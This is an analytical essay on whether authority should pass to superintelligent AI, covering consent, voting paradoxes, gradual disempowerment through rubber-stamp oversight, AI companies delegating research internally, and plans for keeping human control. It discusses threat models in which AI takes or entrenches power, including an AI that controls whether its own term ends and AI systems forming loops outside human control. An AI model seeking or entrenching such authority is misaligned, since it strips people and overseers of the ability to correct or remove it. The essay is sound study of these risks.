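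A defender could reply that government is already hard to understand. Few voters can explain how a central bank sets interest rates. An honest superintelligence could explain each decision to each citizen in words that person understands, and answer questions at any time. It could also let millions of people take part, much as the Habermas Machine does for small groups.

This is probably right about routine decisions, and it might make government more open. It works less well when a decision has no short explanation. Suppose the AI closes a hospital after weighing 10,000 considerations that affect one another, and gives residents the five most important. A resident could refute all five without refuting the decision. By contrast, other economists can follow and attack central bankers' reasoning, and a parliament that dislikes the results can change the bank's instructions.

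### Teslo: consent and later generations

Even a handover to AI that went well seems to Teslo more like a dystopia. People would be comfortable and well cared for, but they would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, she says that Silicon Valley used to promise people more control over their lives, and that AI is the first technology whose stated goal is to reduce that control.

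Each citizen has very little individual control to lose in a handover to AI. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Many people would happily exchange that chance for a better hospital, but a handover would also end the voters' shared power to remove a president.

A referendum could supply the missing consent, at least from the people who voted for the change, but not from people born later. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem about ordinary constitutions in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when a law passes will be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that no law or constitution should last longer than that without renewal. By his rule, a handover to AI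 that voters approved in 2030 would need renewal by 2049.

However, every generation makes choices that bind the next, and refusing AI rule would be one of them. Children born in 2050 might prefer a cure for a disease to a vote. An aligned AI could also hold Jefferson's referendum every 19 years and step down if it lost. That would meet much of the objection, provided that people could still run a government, but it would also make the AI much more like an elected president than a god.

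### Zhou: no single will can stand for everyone

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) argues that there is no single thing for an AI ruler to be aligned with, because every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills fighting for control. He therefore rejects the hope that an AI could work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In his view, no settlement can let all the conflicting wills win, and a permanent peace would create permanent losers with good reason to reject it.

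A standard puzzle about voting supports part of this. Suppose a town has money for one of three things, and its residents form three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New wards | Home care | Lower taxes |
| B | Home care | Lower taxes | New wards |
| C | Lower taxes | New wards | Home care |

Two thirds of the residents prefer new wards to home care, two thirds prefer home care to lower taxes, and two thirds prefer lower taxes to new wards. Whichever of the three the AI chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Even if the AI knew every resident's ranking, it could not find out what the town wants, because the rankings contain no single collective preference.

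The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. No rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and not letting one person dictate the result.

A superintelligence might avoid Arrow's theorem, which uses only people's rankings of the options, by also measuring how strongly people feel. If group A cares desperately about the wards and the others hardly mind, building wards looks right. But more intelligence does not settle the political choices this requires, such as how to compare one person's desperation with another's and whether strong feelings deserve extra weight at all.

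Human governments face the same puzzle, so it doesn't show that people would rule better. But elections give the losing side another chance. If the town builds the wards this year, supporters of home care can look for allies and try to win a later vote. Zhou values this continuing struggle for its own sake and thinks conflict is often productive.

His argument is strongest against God, which would settle every conflict permanently, and weaker against a Night Watchman that left people to argue. But even a Night Watchman would have to decide what counts as violence, and people disagree about whether abortion and factory farming count.

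Zhou also thinks that AI is already making people more alike. He recognises Claude's style in conference talks, videos and articles people send him. This is one writer's impression, but if everyone took advice from the same AI for long enough, their wills might conflict less. As a ruler, that AI would then appear to represent them better than it did at the start.

### Who holds which view

Teslo guesses that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams gives this some support, since he considers the view mainstream among effective altruists, a movement with strong links to AI safety and to Anthropic. But he cites her estimate himself, and they observe the same social circles, so their views are not independent evidence.

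Public support for giving AI a role in government varies widely with the poll question. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that 25 per cent of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Two years later, it asked about replacing some members of parliament with an AI, and 51 per cent of Europeans approved. Approval was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of people in Britain and 60 per cent in the United States were opposed. Answers to the second question may reflect dislike of politicians as much as trust in machines. Both polls were taken before most people had used a chatbot.

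More recent surveys tend to cover other questions. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, which is little evidence of who they think should govern. Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. He is probably right about the God form of handover, but the IE University results suggest that some weaker forms might have considerable support.

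The dispute about Dario Amodei concerns both what he has said and what others infer from it. On 25 November he said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. His earlier remarks, which Mills collected, are about particular areas of life. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical" cases to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which directly contradicts the view that better decisions are enough to justify authority.

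Critics also cite a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which came to light in a lawsuit and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval and notes that the words were not Amodei's. Parekh reports that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the closest picture of a good future. In those books, benevolent machine Minds run a civilisation in which humans live very well. Williams relies on Amodei's writing and on what he calls much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. According to Parekh, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". But Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has publicly rejected the silent consensus that AI will take over.

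Both sides had commercial reasons for what they said. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that Anthropic had gone public the week before, when a reputation for wanting to end human rule was unlikely to help the company. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times observed that he did not address his own earlier remarks.

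Amodei's public statements, taken together, support delegating a great deal to AI but oppose handing control over to it. Mowshowitz, who also opposes a handover, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's record. Williams may still be right that the company's plans would end in a handover, but that wouldn't show that Amodei wants one. A colleague's remark is better evidence of the colleague's views than of Amodei's.

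Sam Altman of OpenAI has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, he and co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but a company cannot pursue both aims for ever.

OpenAI's employees do not all speak about this as its chief executive does. Dean Ball rejects the silent consensus too, but his essay carries a note that the views are his own. Mowshowitz quotes an employee who writes as "roon" and says that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that for decades the organisations that gave more of themselves to the coming of AI have done best. That is a prediction about incentives and doesn't amount to approval. Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, wants people to keep control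 by using AI to monitor AI, but expects them to lose it on the present path. Mowshowitz sees no stable alternative to handover in any of these statements.

Some opponents reject AI rule on religious grounds. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

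The Pope's position is hard to reconcile with any of Alexander's five forms, since even a Night Watchman uses force. It may also conflict with Amodei's remarks about life-critical cases and autonomous weapons, depending on how much oversight remains. The position doesn't require a religious premise. If an AI with legal personhood closed the wrong hospital, the company that built it and the minister who appointed it could both say the decision was not theirs.

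### Who benefits from calling it inevitable

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the whole discussion helps the people who build AI. He says the people who predict superintelligence most loudly run the companies trying to create it. By warning of a godlike machine, they present themselves as the only people who can keep it safe, which gives others a reason to fund them and leave the decisions to them. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to harms already happening, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers.

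He finds the same shift of attention in regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but put its strictest requirements on developers of very large future models. Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. This evidence is mixed, because the order made the biggest companies share safety information with the government, which is unexpected if the story is supposed to protect them from regulation.

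A claim can be true even when the people making it benefit from it. Drug companies profit from saying that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. We can find out whether AI can prove theorems or run a shop by testing it, whoever benefits from the answer. Teslo dislikes handover as much as O'Sullivan does, but she found that the people she met in San Francisco sincerely believed in it and were not repeating marketing.

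O'Sullivan's argument matters more where tests are not available. Outsiders have to take forecasts of superintelligence partly on trust, and they should trust a forecast less when the forecaster is selling shares. Belief that AI rule is inevitable can also help to make it true. If voters and officials think they can't prevent a handover, they won't try, and companies can then cite the lack of resistance as a sign that nobody could have stopped it. Even if nobody could prevent AI rule, that would not make it legitimate.

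## How authority would pass to AI, and whether it could be taken back

Authority could pass to AI in two ways, whether or not the AI has a right to it. A government could grant it in a single decision, such as a law or a referendum. Or firms, agencies and states could each delegate a little more every year because their rivals do, until people have lost control without anyone deciding that they should.

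A deliberate grant of authority is easier to oppose because voters can argue about it beforehand and attach conditions, such as an expiry date. But conditions only work while somebody other than the new ruler can enforce them. In 1933 the German parliament allowed Hitler's government to make laws without it for four years. When the four years ran out, his party controlled the parliament, which renewed the power. An AI that ran the police and the courts could likewise control whether its own term ended.

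### A sign-off that becomes a formality

The second route is harder to notice. Suppose a lender requires a credit manager to approve every personal loan. As AI takes over preparing applications for approval, the firm handles more of them, but the manager still works eight hours a day and so has less time for each one.

| Year | Applications a day | Time for each | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
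| 1 | 40 | 12 minutes | Reads the whole file |
| 3 | 400 | 72 seconds | Reads the AI's summary |
| 6 | 4,000 | 7 seconds | Approves a list |

In year four she still rejects some loans that the AI recommends. The firm checks and finds that most of those borrowers repaid other lenders on time, so it asks her to intervene less. Meanwhile a rival has begun to approve loans within a minute, day and night. Every step is sensible, and on paper she still has the final say on every loan. By the time she retires, nobody at the firm has assessed an application from scratch for years.

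European data protection law offers some protection. It restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone, and regulators have said that a person who approves those decisions without really reviewing them doesn't count as human involvement. But a regulator would have to show that seven seconds is too short for a real review, even when the firm's AI has a better record than its manager.

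Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose out to firms without it. How fast this happens depends on how much faster the less supervised firms grow. If closely supervised firms start with 90 per cent of a market and grow by 3 per cent a year while the others grow by 8 per cent, they keep a majority for 46 years. If the rates are 5 and 25 per cent, they lose it in under 13 years. Firms also copy successful rivals, which would shorten both periods.

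### Why it matters who does the work

Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues infer that the economy mostly produces what people want because people earn money by working and then spend it. If AI does the work, less of the money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers would have bought.

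States also depend on people's taxes, and on officials and soldiers who can refuse to apply the law or keep order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz adds that people have some influence because they could stop working, and that they lose it once the system can do without them.

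The comparison with oil is useful but inconclusive. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, so already strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But Norway also kept taxing its citizens heavily and still needed them to staff its army.

The third part of the argument is about culture. An idea that destroyed its believers used to stop spreading, because nobody was left to pass it on. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea whatever it did to people.

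These systems might fail to correct one another. If workers lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. The income would protect people only if they kept their political influence, which would be weakening for the same reason as their wages.

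All of this could happen without an AI disobeying anyone. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but decide less and less. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

### Whether ownership, votes and law would hold

Tom Davidson is unconvinced. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that human wages would disappear, but points out that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left.

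Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If engineers had solved alignment, each of them could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where current policy was heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that a world in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If people lost power slowly, they would also have time to study what was happening and respond.

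*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* answers the point about ownership with the example of the industrial revolution. Landowners kept their land, but industrialists who started with much less overtook them because factories earned higher returns and could expand faster. People might likewise keep everything they own and still end up with a tiny share of the economy. Davidson replies that AI can invest on its owners' behalf, and that a landowner who bought railway shares in time did well. That works for people who have something to invest, but everyone else would depend on taxes and votes.

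A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper asked which of today's safeguards would fail first. One of the paper's authors expected it to be the refusal to give AI strong legal rights. An AI with property rights could keep what it earned, which would make Davidson's argument about ownership much weaker. The commenter remained doubtful and asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of the machines.

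Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and include only feedback that makes things worse. People react to what they expect, so serious conflict over AI could begin well before anyone builds the AI that people fear.

The events of 2026 partly support him and show that opposition can exist and still fail. In July, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. In September the heads of several companies also called for pacing. But President Trump called the idea a hoax, as Parekh reports, and told the United Nations that America would reject any "globalist"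 scheme to control AI.

The critics have the stronger argument that some people would keep control of an aligned AI. This is little comfort to most people, because the outcome the critics think is more likely leaves power with a few others.

### What makes authority hard to take back

Skills would disappear first. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning a job once they think AI will take it over, even before it does. If a country stopped training radiologists, and their careers lasted 40 years, half of them would still be working after 20 years. If training then resumed, the first new specialists would qualify about 12 years later, when only a fifth of the original radiologists would be left. The country could keep a small training programme going as insurance, but a health service short of money would be under pressure to cut it.

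Other organisations also come to depend on the AI. A hospital that lets AI manage its rota, orders and records can't return to paper overnight, and its suppliers' systems may accept orders only from other machines. Switching back gets harder every year, even if no one has yet found a reason to do it.

Speed makes mistakes harder to undo. If an AI revises prices every minute and the board meets once a month, the AI makes about 43,000 revisions between meetings, each building on the last. The board can restore the old prices, but it can't bring back suppliers that went bankrupt in the meantime.

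The most serious obstacle to taking authority back may be the people who direct the AI. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who could desert. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that automated armies and bureaucracies would remove this check, and that a regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep using copies of it to replace its workforce. The company that built the army might also be able to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI alone, since a takeover is easier with help from powerful people.

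An AI might therefore accept being switched off, but the person in charge of it might refuse to switch it off. Technical work on making AI accept correction doesn't solve this problem, and could help such a person by making the AI more obedient.

### What is happening inside AI companies

The companies that build AI are also among the first to delegate important work to it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, warned that these companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, and that governance of such use "appears absent". They were especially concerned that AI systems using other AI systems could form self-reinforcing loops outside human control.

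Delegation is growing quickly. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. This is still delegation if a person can cancel the projects Claude leads. But the share rose this much in less than eight months, so a regulator that collected figures once a year could miss most of the change. Apollo, in a warning about handoff that Mowshowitz summarises, calls for companies to report to the government how much of their research process they have automated.

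Existing law requires much less. Toner and colleagues found in January that the first transparency laws for advanced AI do not focus on signs of automated research. Apollo Research lists several legal texts that mention loss of control, including California's Senate Bill 53, Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the European Union's code of practice and a US Senate bill. The Californian law requires large developers to summarize for the state any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a developer could comply while letting AI run all its research.

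Under older rules in company law, directors of a company registered in Delaware must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director. The imaginary lender would meet these requirements too.

Outside inspection is voluntary so far. In September the leading companies promised evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed this but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources. By December Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models might act against users.

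### Which decisions can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems can be left for superintelligence to solve, but that people must decide early if a problem will arrive before superintelligence does or if the chance to solve it will disappear by then. They therefore reject the view that aligning superintelligence is the only urgent task because it could then solve every other problem.

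| Decision | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to govern nanotechnology | Mostly | The technology will probably arrive late |
| How to stop a small group from seizing power with AI | No | The group could succeed with weaker AI and then control the superintelligence |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Early rules last; the main space treaty is almost 60 years old |
| Who holds office when superintelligence arrives | No | Terms of office last for years |
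| Whether rival countries will share power | No | The winner would have no reason to agree afterwards |

The agreement in the last row depends on countries not knowing who will win. Before they know, a country might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them. The average is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Once a country has won, it would only lose by keeping its promise, so the agreement also has to bind the winner.

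AI researchers also have a limited time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could refuse to work for companies that cross agreed lines, but would lose most of this influence once AI did their jobs. The signatures of the 1,300 employees would then matter less too, because their employers would no longer need them.

The same test fairly clearly favors delaying any grant of irrevocable authority to AI. Delay would mean losing whatever benefit that authority brings over delegation, which could include saved lives. But people could still grant it later if delegation went well, while they couldn't withdraw it if they had granted it too soon.

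### Plans for keeping control

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for slowing down. Its scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which companies would otherwise have built in 2030. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", which adapts nuclear deterrence to data centres.

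In a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, the AI systems of the 2030s do an enormous amount of work under limits that governments have negotiated. The world economy grows about 200-fold in the decade, and a Citizen's Dividend shares out the gains. At this stage people are still delegating to AI. The AI Futures Project wants to avoid a situation in which a tiny group, or even one person, briefly controls the world's only superintelligences. Spreading them among many companies helps prevent this, but it does less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because dozens of companies could each hand over a little more authority to keep up with the rest.

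One reader, Csaba Tóth, objected that the scenario neglects politics. He argued that American leaders would take over the AI companies if they really believed that superintelligence was coming and was dangerous.

Others would rely on many AI systems that answer to many human institutions. Parekh favours this and thinks a handover to a few companies and governments is more likely in the next decade. In Scott Alexander's Parliament of Angels, one version of the many-system approach, every person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of study. Boaz Barak's plan to use AI to monitor AI also depends on aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz notes that this requires limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

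The remaining option is to not build superintelligence. An open letter in March 2023 asked companies to pause the training of the largest models for six months, and none did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban could be lifted, so unlike a handover of authority to AI, it keeps open the choice of whether to build superintelligence.

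### Are all the alternatives unstable?

Mowshowitz thinks every alternative he has seen is either worse than handover or would fall apart, except not building superintelligence. One way to test this is to ask when a country would keep to an agreement that limits AI. Let p be the chance that others catch a cheat in time, L what the cheat then loses, and G what it gains if nobody catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if

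p · L ≥ (1 − p) · G

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, detection has to be 91 per cent likely, and if it is a hundred times the loss, 99 per cent. Davidson compares the situation to a repeated game, in which players cooperate because they will meet again. The comparison is reasonable for most disputes about AI, but a country that secretly built superintelligence might not need to cooperate with the others again.

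Each part of the plan in *AI 2040* improves one of these numbers. Public research makes cheating easier to detect, the threat to data centres increases the penalty, and having many companies near the frontier reduces what a cheater would gain. Nobody knows whether this would be enough, but the plan isn't obviously doomed.

Mowshowitz's argument is stronger when applied to plans that have no enforced limit. Many AIs under human institutions would still compete, and the institutions that delegated most would tend to win. Roon, the OpenAI employee, says that organisations end up hastening AI whatever their original goal. Teslo adds that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own.

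But a ban has to satisfy the same inequality, since a country that broke it would gain at least as much. Its one advantage is that inspectors can look for large data centres more easily than they can judge how much authority an AI holds inside a ministry. But a ban gets harder to enforce if software keeps improving. At Tadepalli's estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in five years, so the ban would probably have to cover some research as well.

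The plans therefore differ less in stability than Mowshowitz suggests. Both a ban and a slowdown need America and China to agree and be able to check on each other. IFP, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report, recommends using the two governments' existing talks on AI to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Handover doesn't avoid the problem. If America gave authority to one AI and China to another, the two AIs would have to decide whether to trust each other, and people might no longer be able to stop the race.
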